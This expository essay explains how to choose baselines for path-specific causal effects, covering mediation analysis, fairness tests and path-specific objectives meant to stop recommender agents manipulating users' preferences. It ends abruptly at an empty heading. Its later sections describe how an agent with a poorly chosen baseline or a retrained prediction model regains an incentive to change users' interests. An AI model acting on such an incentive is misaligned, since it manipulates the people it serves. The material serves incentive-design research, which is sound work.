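# Choosing the Baseline for Blocked Causal Paths

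## What it means to block a causal path and why a baseline is needed

An action can affect an outcome in several ways, and people often care about only some of them. A drug company may ask how well its drug works apart from the effect of the aspirin that patients take for headaches the drug causes. A court asks whether an employer turned down an applicant because of her sex, leaving aside any effect of sex on her qualifications. The makers of a program that recommends posts may want it to earn clicks by showing people what they like, without changing what they like. Each case requires a model in which the causal paths that should not count are blocked. The variables on those paths still need values, which come from a baseline. A baseline is a reference action, policy or recorded state that replaces the action under study on the blocked paths.

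The standard example is a birth-control pill, which Germund Hesslow brought into the philosophy of causation in 1976. The pill produces a chemical in the blood that promotes thrombosis (clots in blood vessels), but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. So the pill raises the risk along one path and lowers it along another. The two effects may even cancel, so that women on the pill get thrombosis as often as women off it. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2001) wants to isolate the chemical path because it reflects a stable biological relationship, whereas the total effect varies with marital status and anything else that changes a woman's chance of becoming pregnant.

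The obvious way to isolate what the pill does apart from its effect on pregnancy is to hold pregnancy fixed and compare women on and off the pill. But if the chemical is more dangerous during pregnancy, the answer with every woman pregnant will differ from the answer with none pregnant. In *Path-Specific Effects*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger observes that any such choice looks arbitrary, because once pregnancy no longer depends on its usual causes, nothing settles what value it should take. Weinberger's solution, which builds on Pearl's, is to consider a woman who goes from not taking the pill to taking it, with the change affecting her only through the chemical. Her pregnancy status then has a definite value, the one it would have had if she had not taken the pill.

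Each woman has to keep her own value for pregnancy, because the pill can affect two populations differently even when their average is the same. In two hypothetical towns, half the women would become pregnant without the pill, and the chemical in the pill causes clots only in pregnant women with a certain blood type. The pill has a large effect apart from pregnancy in the town where the women who would become pregnant have that blood type, and no such effect in the town where they don't.

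Pearl calls the quantity that uses each person's own baseline value the natural direct effect. The controlled direct effect sets the intermediate variable to one chosen level for everybody. The two can differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. Without treatment this patient takes no aspirin, so the natural direct effect of treatment on recovery is zero, but the controlled direct effect is nonzero when aspirin is fixed at some positive dose. Which one to use depends on the purpose. A manufacturer that plans to eliminate the headache its drug causes needs the natural effect, because its future patients will still take whatever aspirin they take for other reasons.

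### Graphs, equations and counterfactuals

To state any of this exactly one needs a causal model. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects directly, with no loops. The pill case needs three nodes, for the pill X, pregnancy M and thrombosis Y, and three arrows: X → M, M → Y and X → Y. The last arrow stands for the chemical, which the modeller can leave out as a separate node. A structural equation then gives each variable as a function of the variables with arrows into it and of a background factor, u, that collects everything the modeller omitted. All the chance in the model sits in the background factors. Once they are fixed, the equations determine the rest. (Models of this kind go by the name of structural causal models.)

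In the simplest version the equations are linear:

M = aX + u₁

Y = bM + cX + u₂

Switching X from 0 to 1 adds c to Y directly and ab through pregnancy, for a total of ab + c. The direct effect is c whatever value pregnancy takes, so it doesn't matter how that value is chosen. If we add a term dXM to the second equation, so that the pill acts differently in pregnant women, the direct effect at pregnancy level m becomes c + dm, and we have to choose a value for m.

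An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation in the model with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Y(1) is the value of Y after an intervention that sets X to 1. To get a counterfactual about a particular woman, one runs this calculation with her background factors, which stay the same in every scenario. Counterfactuals can also be nested. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is her outcome if she takes the pill but has the pregnancy status she would have had without it. The natural direct effect of the pill on her is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

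*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a more everyday example. A lecturer has not put a lecture online and wonders how the students would score on a test if they attended as they would have with the lecture online. The students in this scenario have no recording to watch, so their scores change only through the effect that putting the lecture online would have had on attendance.

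### Pearl's definition, step by step

The same idea extends to any set of paths. Take the chain X → Z → W → Y and add two arrows, X → W and Z → Y. Three paths now lead from X to Y: the long one through Z and then W, a shortcut through W alone, and a shortcut through Z alone. The equations are:

Z = f(X, u₁)

W = g(Z, X, u₂)

Y = h(Z, W, u₃)

Suppose only the long path should count. Holding either Z or W fixed would block it, because the influence must pass through both. Pearl therefore blocks individual arrows and lets the variables change. Each arrow corresponds to one argument of one equation, and that argument takes either its candidate value or its baseline value.

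Write x₁ for the candidate action, the one under evaluation, and x₀ for the baseline action. Begin by running the whole model under x₀, which yields z₀, w₀ and the baseline outcome y₀. Then run it again under x₁, with these inputs:

| Equation | Argument | Arrow | Value it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | X | open | candidate, x₁ |
| W | Z | open | candidate, z₁ = f(x₁, u₁) |
| W | X | blocked | baseline, x₀ |
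| Y | W | open | the new W, g(z₁, x₀, u₂) |
| Y | Z | blocked | baseline, z₀ |

The path-specific effect is the outcome of the second run minus the outcome of the first:

h(z₀, g(z₁, x₀, u₂), u₃) − y₀

Z has two values at once here. W depends on the value Z takes under the candidate action, while Y depends on the value Z would have taken under the baseline.

For example, suppose Z = 1 + 2X, W = Z + X and Y = Z × W, ignoring the background factors, and compare X = 1 with a baseline of X = 0. Under the baseline, Z, W and Y all equal 1. Under the candidate action with every path open, Z is 3, W is 4 and Y is 12, so the total effect is 11. With only the long path (X → Z → W → Y) open, Z rises to 3, W becomes 3 + 0 = 3, and Y becomes 1 × 3 = 3, so the effect along that path is 2. Calculated the same way, the effect is 1 for the shortcut through W (X → W → Y) and 2 for the shortcut through Z (X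 → Z → Y). These three effects add up to 5, and the remaining 6 comes from the paths acting together. In a linear model, the path effects would add up to the total effect.

Measuring such effects is harder than defining them. Pearl reports that, as James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed out in 1992, finding a natural direct effect by experiment would in general require testing the same people twice, with and without the treatment. Ordinary data are enough if the model has no hidden common causes and nothing else influences both the action and the intermediate variable. The natural direct effect is then an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each level of the intermediate variable is under the baseline. Pearl notes that data cannot determine the effect along the long path in the graph above, even without hidden common causes. This is because the effect depends on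 two values of Z, and any one person only ever has one of them. An analyst has to get the other from an equation, a simulation or a further assumption.

### The baseline's two jobs

The baseline has two roles in this calculation. It supplies y₀, the outcome subtracted at the end, and it supplies x₀ and z₀, the values that go into the equations along the blocked arrows (the transmitted values). These roles are easy to confuse because Pearl's definition uses the same reference action for both.

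Suppose a doctor wants to compare two pills by what they do to one patient apart from pregnancy. Her risks of thrombosis, again invented, are these, in cases per 10,000:

| | Not pregnant | Pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| No pill | 2 | 10 |
| Pill A | 5 | 20 |
| Pill B | 7 | 12 |

If the baseline is no contraception, and she would then become pregnant, pill A adds 10 to her risk and pill B adds 2, so pill B is better. If the baseline is a barrier method that works and has no effect of its own on thrombosis, she would not be pregnant, and pill A adds 3 while pill B adds 5, so pill A is better. The ranking changes only because the transmitted value, her pregnancy status, changes. The subtraction doesn't affect the ranking, because within each comparison it takes the same number off both pills, 10 in one and 2 in the other.

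Measuring the size of an effect requires both parts of the baseline, the subtracted outcome and the transmitted values. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make clear in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that an artificial agent choosing the best action can ignore the subtracted outcome, because it is the same for every candidate action. The agent still needs the transmitted values, and a poor choice of them can lead it to the wrong action.

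### What an agent has an incentive to control

In this literature, an agent is a system that picks actions to do well on some objective. The designer expresses the objective as a reward, a number the agent receives based on how things turn out, and the agent's utility is the sum of its rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, possibly with some randomness. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility, where the expectation averages over the background factors.

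A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some nodes as decisions and others as utilities. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram for a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. The program observes a step count because it cannot measure physical activity directly. A decision node has no equation until somebody supplies a policy. The diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and one can compute counterfactuals in it as before.

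Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to find out which parts of the world an agent would influence as a means to its reward. Their example is a program that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. The posts D affect the user's opinions O, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks U. To test whether the program stands to gain or lose through its effect on opinions, they compare two quantities under an optimal policy. E[U] is the expected number of clicks. E[U(O(d))] is the expected number when the posts stay as the policy chose them, but the user holds the opinions that some other posts, d, would have produced. The program has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions if, under every optimal policy, the two quantities differ for some d, given what the program observes. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post by the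 Causal Incentives Working Group (Everitt, Fox and colleagues), illustrates this by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through the opinions and one that acts through everything else. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive checks whether any directed path runs from the decision through the variable in question to a utility node, as D → O → U does here. If the diagram is correct and contains no such path, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that variable, whatever the equations are. If there is a path, some equations give the agent the incentive and others may not, and the test doesn't measure how strong the incentive might be. The test applies to single decisions. To use it on an agent that acts many times, one can assume fixed policies for all the decisions but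 one, or treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

The opinions the user held before the program showed any posts fail the test. Clicks depend on them, and the program would do better if it could set them, but no arrow runs from its posts to those earlier opinions. An older notion, the intervention incentive, would have included them. Carey and colleagues objected that under that notion a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to cause it. The definition also excludes side effects. If the posts changed the user's sleep, and sleep didn't affect clicks, the program would have no instrumental control incentive on sleep but could still harm it.

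In Pearl's terms, an instrumental control incentive is a natural indirect effect, meaning the effect of the decision on utility through one variable, with everything else held as it was. This suggests that the designer can remove the incentive by blocking the path through opinions in the agent's objective. The result is what Farquhar and colleagues call a path-specific objective. But clicks still depend on opinions, so the objective needs some opinions to put into the click equation, and it can't use the ones that the program's own posts produced. The missing pregnancy value was the same problem. Blocking the path also changes only how the agent is scored, so real users still read the posts and form opinions from them.

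Farquhar and colleagues name some of what the designer must then decide: a default action, a policy for the agent's later steps, and a way of estimating the transmitted values. Spelled out in a workable order, the choices are:

1. Which way the comparison runs, since exchanging the baseline and the candidate action can change the size of a path-specific effect as well as its sign.
2. Which paths the agent's objective counts, and how the baseline enters it.
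3. Whether the baseline can be doing nothing, what doing nothing amounts to for this agent, and whether the comparison starts when the agent is first switched on or at its latest action.
4. Whether to take the transmitted values from a policy that the designer trusts, from a forecast of how the variable usually changes, or from a recorded earlier state.
5. Whether the agent's own policy can serve as the baseline.
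6. How to test a baseline in experiments before relying on it.
7. Which effects on people the baseline will count as influence, and which it will treat as the normal course of things.

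## Choosing the reference value in a causal comparison

Any two actions can be compared in two ways, depending on which one is the reference value. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If the reference is no treatment, he takes no aspirin, so the drug's natural direct effect is zero. If the reference is treatment, the direct effect is what he would lose by stopping the drug but continuing the aspirin. He would lose the treatment's entire benefit, so the direct effect is as large as the total effect.

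Both answers are correct, for different purposes. The manufacturer that plans to eliminate the headache needs the first. A doctor wondering whether a patient who takes both the drug and aspirin could manage on aspirin alone needs the second. A doctor who plans to prescribe a set dose of aspirin with the drug needs the controlled direct effect at that dose. Anyone who wants to know how much the drug helps people given their current aspirin habits needs the total effect, as Pearl notes.

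### Natural effects in both directions

Pearl writes x* for the baseline and x for the candidate action, here x₀ and x₁. M is the intermediate variable, which statisticians call the mediator. Where the natural direct effect changes the action alone, the natural indirect effect leaves the action at the baseline and gives the mediator the value it would have had under the candidate action. Averaged over a population:

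NDE(x₀ → x₁) = E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]

NIE(x₀ → x₁) = E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀)]

For the aspirin patient, the indirect effect is what would happen if the doctor withheld the drug and gave him the aspirin he would have taken with it. If aspirin alone does nothing for his disease, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment cures him.

So the total effect is not, in general, the sum of the two. Theorem 3 in Pearl's paper gives the correct relation, and the proof takes two lines. Exchange x₀ and x₁ in the first definition to get the direct effect of going back from the candidate action to the baseline:

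NDE(x₁ → x₀) = E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₁)]

Its first term is also the first term of NIE(x₀ → x₁), so subtracting one effect from the other removes it:

NIE(x₀ → x₁) − NDE(x₁ → x₀) = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]

The right-hand side is the total effect, so the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The same steps with Y(x₁, M(x₀)) as the shared term show that the total effect also equals NDE(x₀ → x₁) − NIE(x₁ → x₀).

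In the linear model of the pill, M = aX + u₁ and Y = bM + cX + u₂, this reduces to the familiar sum. Going from X = 0 to X = 1 directly adds c to Y and going back subtracts c, so subtracting the reverse effect is the same as adding the forward one. If we add an interaction term dXM to the equation for Y, the direct effect becomes c + dm at mediator level m. The forward comparison holds the mediator at u₁, its value without the action, and the reverse comparison holds it at a + u₁, so the two direct effects differ in size by ad. The direction therefore matters only if the action changes the mediator (a ≠ 0) and the mediator changes the action's direct effect (d ≠ 0).

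The two directions agree whenever the action and the mediator contribute to the outcome separately, even if each contribution is nonlinear. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006) point out in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* that without interaction the direct effect doesn't depend on how one sets the mediator, but they expect interaction in many practical applications.

### Where the missing effect goes

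Health education may improve people's health directly and also by getting them to exercise, an example that comes from Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*. Imagine a woman who exercises if and only if she takes a course (M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1), with these invented health scores:

| | No exercise | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 0 | 3 |
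| Course | 2 | 10 |

The course takes her from 0 to 10. How much of that is direct depends on whether the calculation uses her exercise without the course or with it:

| Effect | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 2 |
| Total direct | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 7 |
| Pure indirect | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 3 |
| Total indirect | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | 8 |

The names "pure" and "total" go back to Robins and Greenland. A pure effect leaves the other path at its baseline value, and a total effect leaves it at the value it has under the candidate action. Some statisticians avoid these names because it is confusing that a "total direct effect" is only part of the total effect. The pure direct effect and the total indirect effect add up to the total effect of 10, as do the pure indirect effect and the total direct effect, but the two pure effects add up to only 5.

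Tyler VanderWeele's three-way decomposition, which Lee sets out alongside several rivals, puts the missing 5 in a term of its own, the mediated interaction:

[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)] × [M(1) − M(0)] = (10 − 2 − 3 + 0) × 1 = 5

The first bracket measures how much more the course and the exercise do together than separately. The second measures how much the course changes exercise. All of the aspirin patient's recovery is mediated interaction.

 

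*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives another such case, from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins work alone, so both pure effects are zero. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, complain that statisticians often treat the interaction term as a nuisance when it can carry clinical information. For the woman in the example, it shows a planner that neither an exercise class alone (3 points) nor a course that doesn't get her to exercise (2 points) comes close to the effect of the two together.

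The three-way split still depends on the direction. It is 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 for the change from no course to the course, and −7 − 8 + 5 = −10 for the reverse. The interaction stays at 5, while the other two parts change in both size and sign.

Lee tries to decide which two-way split is better by asking in whom the interaction occurs. The interaction requires both the course and the exercise, so once people take the course, it occurs in everyone who then exercises, including those who would have exercised anyway. On this view the interaction belongs entirely with the direct effect, which gives 7 + 3. The other split, 2 + 8, puts part of the interaction into each term whenever some people exercise without the course. But Lee also finds that the preference flips if the labels "treatment" and "control" are swapped, so the argument favors one split only after someone has chosen the baseline.

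*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) recommends choosing the split that fits the research question. Researchers who assume a direct effect and ask whether some of the benefit also runs through the mediator should use the pure direct and total indirect effects (2 + 8). Those who assume a mediated effect and ask whether the treatment also works in other ways should use the pure indirect and total direct effects (3 + 7). Those who only want to describe what happens should present both splits. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that researchers ask the first question more often than the second, and they know of no methodological paper that presents only the second split. This guidance is better than Lee's because researchers can apply it before seeing any numbers, but two teams with the same data may report that exercise carries 80% or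 30% of the effect, depending on which question they ask.

With more paths there are more choices. In Pearl's three-path graph with Z = 1 + 2X, W = Z + X and Y = Z × W, the total effect was 11, but the effects along the separate paths added up to only 5. To make the parts add up to 11, one can open the paths one at a time and leave each of them open:

| Order of opening | Through Z and W | Through W alone | Through Z alone |
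|---|---|---|---|
| Z and W, then W, then Z | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Z, then W, then Z and W | 6 | 3 | 2 |

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* applies this method to two mediators.

The paper labels each effect with three digits, one for each of the other paths. A digit is 0 if that path is at its baseline value and 1 if it is at its candidate value, so each effect has eight versions. The paper also criticises an earlier practice of dividing the all-zero version of each effect by the sum of the all-zero versions. That sum need not equal the total effect, so the resulting proportions are not shares of the total effect.

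### Whose values count in discrimination cases

Not taking a drug is a natural baseline for comparison. Sex and race have no natural baseline, and the choice of one determines which group's qualifications are used in the calculation.

Pearl works from a 1996 ruling by an American appeals court, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The court's test was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age and everything else had been the same. Pearl takes men as the baseline. The natural direct effect is then the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

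Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, translate the same ruling using the opposite baseline, female. They consider a woman, keep her qualifications as they are, and ask whether the employer would have hired her if she were a man. This fits a lawsuit by a woman better, since the ruling concerns the employee who complains.

The two readings can give different amounts of discrimination. Suppose an employer hires 50% of qualified men, 30% of qualified women and 10% of unqualified applicants of either sex. Suppose also that 80% of the men who apply are qualified, but only 50% of the women. Treating the men as women would lower their hiring rate by 16 percentage points, from 42% to 26%. Treating the women as men would raise their rate by 10 points, from 20% to 30%. The results differ because the employer's bias affects only qualified applicants, who make up a larger share of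 the men.

This matters for Nabi and Shpitser's method, which sets upper and lower limits on the unfair effect and looks for the model closest to the data that stays within them. With a limit of 12 points, the employer above would fail with a male baseline and pass with a female one. Even a limit of zero doesn't remove the problem. If the employer were 5 points less likely to hire women than men among qualified applicants, but 20 points more likely among unqualified ones, the average effect could be zero with a male baseline. With a female baseline, treating the women as men would lower their average chance of being hired by 7.5 points.

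In their general definition, Nabi and Shpitser describe giving a path its baseline value as turning the treatment off. That description suits a drug, but sex has no "off" setting, so it doesn't help an analyst choose the baseline group. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), a later paper that adopts their approach, likewise measures the unfair effect from the group coded 0, so whoever codes the data may choose the baseline without noticing.

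Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, name their baseline openly. Their example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women met with more rejections because they applied more often to departments that admitted few people. They regard that path as fair, and they make men the baseline. Their method corrects one applicant at a time:

1. Use the applicant's record and the model's equations to estimate her background factors.
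2. Change her sex to male along the unfair arrows only, and recalculate the variables that those arrows affect.
3. Predict the outcome from the recalculated variables.

Chiappa and Gillam's main objection to Nabi and Shpitser's system is that it has to average over every variable that sex affects along an unfair path, which discards information about the individual. The correction keeps that information and leaves men's predictions unchanged, since men already have the baseline value. In a linear model, switching to a female baseline would shift everyone's score by the same amount and keep the ranking. This shift doesn't matter to a university that fills a fixed number of places, but it does matter to a lender that approves everyone above a fixed score. In a nonlinear model, the ranking can change too.

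A fixed baseline tests only one side of the comparison. If men are the baseline, the test leaves out how a man would have fared as a woman along the unfair paths. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) avoids this by using each person's actual group as the baseline and comparing it with every other group. Each person keeps their own values along the fair paths. With five ethnic groups, this takes 20 comparisons instead of the four needed with a single reference group. *SPARC* (2024) uses no reference group and requires a prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes only along unfair paths. If a model met this requirement for every person and every group, the choice of baseline would make no difference, but it does matter when a test uses averages or tolerates small differences, as tests on real data do.

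Experimenters face the same choice. In one well-known design, they send employers identical résumés under different names, and their choice of résumés determines the qualifications at which they measure direct discrimination. Didelez and colleagues describe the opposite design, in which managers see real résumés from men and women, all labelled as male. Differences in the managers' decisions then reflect the effect of sex through qualifications, with a male baseline. Labelling all the résumés as female would measure that effect with a female baseline.

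### Rules and distributions as baselines

Doctors often treat some patients and not others, so neither "treatment" nor "no treatment" describes current practice. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Rockwell, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares rules for deciding whom to treat. A rule d assigns treatment or no treatment based on a patient's characteristics X. The baseline is another rule, r, such as the standard of care, treating nobody or treating everybody. In the mixed outcome Y(d(X), M(r(X))), the patient gets the treatment that d assigns but has the mediator value they would have had under r. The direct effect of the new rule is the average of this mixed outcome minus the average outcome under r. The indirect effect is the average outcome under d minus the average of the mixed outcome.

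Rockwell and colleagues apply their method to a trial of an intensive lifestyle programme for people whose high blood pressure resists treatment. The control group received standard education and a doctor's advice. An earlier analysis had found that the programme improved thinking skills more in people with more inflammation at the start, which is a reason to offer it selectively. They then ask how much of the benefit of a selective rule comes through mediators such as blood vessel function, fitness and behaviour.

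Patients whom both rules treat alike contribute nothing to the comparison, so the baseline rule also determines which patients count and in which direction their treatment changes. Suppose a clinic has places on the health course for half its patients, all of whom respond like the woman above. Compared with offering the course to nobody, the clinic's rule gains 5 points per patient, of which 1 is direct and 4 run through exercise. Compared with offering it to everybody, the rule loses 5 points per patient, of which 3.5 are direct and 1.5 run through exercise. The direct share is 20% against the first baseline and 70% against the second. If the standard of care and the new rule each treat some patients the other would not, the result mixes both directions of change, and the analyst should report the two groups separately.

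A baseline can also be a distribution. Demographers comparing death rates in two towns often apply the same age distribution to both, either from one of the towns or from a historical population. Didelez and colleagues similarly define a standardised direct effect as the effect of changing the action while drawing the mediator from one chosen distribution. The natural direct effect is the special case in which that distribution is the one the baseline action would produce. Didelez and colleagues think other distributions will often be of more practical interest, because people can rarely carry out the intervention that a natural effect describes.

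Nguyen and colleagues point out that once a student has taken a college preparation course, nobody can find out how self-aware she would have been without it, so nobody can give her that value. One can at least imagine giving her a value drawn at random from similar students who did not take the course. Nguyen and colleagues recommend effects defined this way to researchers who want to know what a modified programme would do, such as one without the parts that serve only to raise self-awareness. These effects need not add up to the total effect, but they don't consider this a flaw because the purpose is to predict the result of an intervention.

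### Reporting the baseline

"The direct effect was 2" is incomplete unless the report also gives the baseline, the candidate action and the source of the mediator's values. A complete statement would be "Compared with no course, the course raised her score by 2 when her exercise was held at the level it would have had without the course." If the baseline is a rule, the report should state the rule and the number of patients for whom it differs from the candidate rule. If the baseline is a group of people, the report should say which group and why it was chosen.

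Reporting one direction is enough when the decision concerns a change in only one direction. A health service deciding whether to introduce a course should use no course as the baseline, and one deciding whether to close an existing course should use the course. A woman who sues an employer should use her own qualifications as the baseline. The report should give both directions when the aim is to describe an effect, when no group is a better baseline than another, or when readers may use the result both to introduce a measure and to withdraw it.

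Reporting both comparisons usually takes little extra work. Where Pearl's weighted average of controlled direct effects applies, the reverse comparison weights the same effects by how common each mediator level is under the candidate action instead of under the baseline. Both sets of weights come from the same data. If the two results are close, one sentence saying so is enough. If they are far apart, the mediated interaction belongs next to them, because a single percentage for the mediator's share of the effect would hide it.

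## Writing the baseline into an agent's objective

An agent needs a single objective to act on, so its designer has to choose the baseline in advance, whereas an analyst can report a comparison in both directions and leave the choice to the reader.

An early objective of this kind comes from medicine. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, studied how to choose antiretroviral drugs for people with HIV, using data from a treatment programme in Nigeria. Patients often fail to take these drugs as directed, partly because the drugs are toxic. The recorded outcomes therefore mix a drug's chemical effect with its effect on adherence. To isolate the chemical effect, Nabi and colleagues look for the prescribing rule f that maximises

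E[Y(f(W), M(a₀, W), W)]

Here W stands for the patient's characteristics, Y for the outcome, M for adherence and a₀ for a reference drug that is easy to take. The outcome depends on the drug the rule assigns and on the adherence the patient would have shown with the reference drug.

The resulting rule is best only if patients adhere that well. A clinic that followed it without helping patients adhere might prescribe a strong, toxic drug that many of them stop taking. The designer of a recommender deliberately accepts a similar loss by giving up clicks that the program could earn only by changing its users.

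### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into a robust state, for which a designer can write a reward, and a delicate state, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. For example, there may be no acceptable ranking of a person's political beliefs, or the designer may not trust anyone to write one down. In other cases the reward would be illegal, such as a reward for moving a market price that would amount to market manipulation. Even if the designer leaves the delicate state out of the reward function, the agent can still have an incentive to change it, because it can affect things that the reward does count, as opinions affect clicks.

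In their model, the agent acts at each step and receives a reward. Its action and the current state of the world then determine the next robust state and the next delicate state. To define the objective for one action, the designer makes three choices:

1. **The permitted subgraph**, which contains the arrows along which effects count. From the present step onward, Farquhar and colleagues delete every arrow that runs into the delicate state from an action or from the robust state. Deleting only the arrows from actions would leave a detour. A recommender could make a user more loyal, for example, and the extra visits could then change the user's tastes. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so rewards still depend on it.
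2. **The default action**, a₀, which is the baseline.
3. **A policy for the agent's later steps**, π, which is the one the agent currently expects to follow. Fixing the later steps leaves a single decision, as the graphical test for control incentives requires.

The objective is the path-specific effect, in Pearl's sense, of a candidate action a on the agent's total reward U, compared with a₀. Write Z(a₀) for the values that the delicate state would take at all later steps after the default action. Proposition 1 in the paper then amounts to

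path-specific effect of a = U(a, Z(a₀)) − U(a₀, Z(a₀))

with the same background factors in both terms. The proof has two parts. The permitted subgraph contains no path from the action to the delicate state, so an agent that maximises this objective has no instrumental control incentive on that state. For the same reason, the delicate state keeps its default values whatever the candidate action is. What remains is an ordinary total effect, calculated with those values filled in. In practice, the designer computes the agent's total reward as usual but uses Z(a₀) wherever an equation calls for the delicate state.

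The transmitted value Z(a₀) in the first term can affect the choice of a, but the second term, the subtracted outcome, can't because it doesn't contain a.

The second term cancels only when the agent compares actions in the same situation. Suppose a designer instead used a path-specific effect as the reward at every step and trained the agent to maximise the sum. The subtracted outcome would then depend on the situation at each step, which the agent's earlier actions helped to create, so the agent could gain by bringing about situations in which the default action turns out badly.

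### A recommender with three choices

A small invented case shows how much depends on the transmitted value. A program can show a user varied items, sensational items or nothing. Sensational items make the user's interests narrow, and the other two choices leave them broad. The rewards are:

| | Broad interests | Narrow interests |
|---|---|---|
| Varied items | 5 | 2 |
| Sensational items | 4 | 9 |
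| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary agent scores each action with the interests that the action produces. An agent with a path-specific objective scores all three with the same transmitted interests:

| Baseline | Interests used | Varied | Sensational | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary agent) | those the action produces | 5 | 9 | 0 | Sensational |
| Show nothing | broad | 5 | 4 | 0 | Varied |
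| Always show sensational items | narrow | 2 | 9 | 0 | Sensational |

The ordinary agent has a control incentive on the user's interests, since its sensational items would earn 4 instead of 9 if the interests had stayed broad. Neither of the other two agents has one. But the agent with the sensational baseline behaves exactly like the ordinary agent, and its user's interests actually become narrow. Its objective is calculated as if the interests were already narrow, so it gains nothing by narrowing them, but it still chooses sensational items because they suit narrow interests best. Whether such a side effect does harm depends on how stable the delicate state is.

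Between these two baselines there is a threshold. If the user's interests would be narrow with probability p under the baseline, the expected rewards are

Varied: 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p

Sensational: 4(1 − p) + 9p = 4 + 5p

These are equal at p = 1/8, and above that the agent shows sensational items. A default policy that picks one of the three actions at random narrows interests one time in three, even though it may look neutral. Varied items then score 4 and sensational items about 5.7. To judge a baseline, a designer has to work out what it would do to the delicate state.

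The agent's behavior also depends on whether the designer uses the full distribution of the delicate state or only its most likely value. Interests most likely stay broad under the random policy, so a designer who simplified the calculation by assuming broad interests would get an agent that shows varied items.

### Two conditions on the transmitted value

Farquhar and colleagues set two conditions on the designer's estimate for Z(a₀). First, it must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's current action. If it does, the action can affect its own score through the estimate, and the control incentive returns. Surveying users about their interests after they had seen the program's posts would break this condition, because the posts would affect their answers.

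A prediction model can let the baseline shift less visibly. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. They warn that the model has to predict what the original user would click on, excluding the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the recommender offered that post individually. Carey and colleagues suggest learning the model from data in which each user sees only one post. If the operator instead retrained the model every week on clicks from people who had been reading the recommender's posts, the recommender could raise its future reward by changing those people's preferences.

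Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive on one variable makes little practical difference if another variable is a proxy for it. Suppose a designer blocks the path through opinions but not the path through mood, and the posts that make users angry also make their opinions more extreme. An agent with an incentive to make users angry would then choose much the same posts as one with an incentive to change their opinions.

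The second condition is that the transmitted value does not depend on the policy being trained. Standard convergence proofs for learning methods assume that the rewards and the behaviour of the environment stay fixed while the agent learns. If the transmitted value depends on the agent's current policy, changing the policy also changes the objective. Suppose an agent has two actions, and whichever one its policy takes, the resulting transmitted value makes the other score higher. If the agent always switches to the higher-scoring action, it will switch back and forth forever.

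In a closely related problem, the environment reacts to the agent's policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies stable policies, which are optimal in the environment they bring about. It proves that repeated optimisation reaches such a policy if the designer adds a regularising term to the objective and the environment meets certain assumptions. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) explains that a deterministic stable policy may not exist without assumptions about how sharply the environment reacts. Choosing at random among several policies guarantees only a weaker, local kind of stability. In one of Mandal's examples, every such mixture falls short of full stability by at least a fixed amount.

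Breaking the second condition is less serious than breaking the first. The agent may still train well, but the usual guarantees no longer apply. A baseline that follows the agent's own policy need not create a control incentive if the current action doesn't affect the transmitted value.

The objective defined above can break the second condition, because the steps after the default action still follow π, the policy that the agent expects to use. Suppose a recommender's default action is to show nothing today, but π shows sensational items from tomorrow on. Interests then narrow in the baseline too, and the transmitted value changes whenever training changes π. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this in practice by taking the delicate state from a separate default policy, a forecasting rule or a recorded value.

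### When the baseline makes no difference

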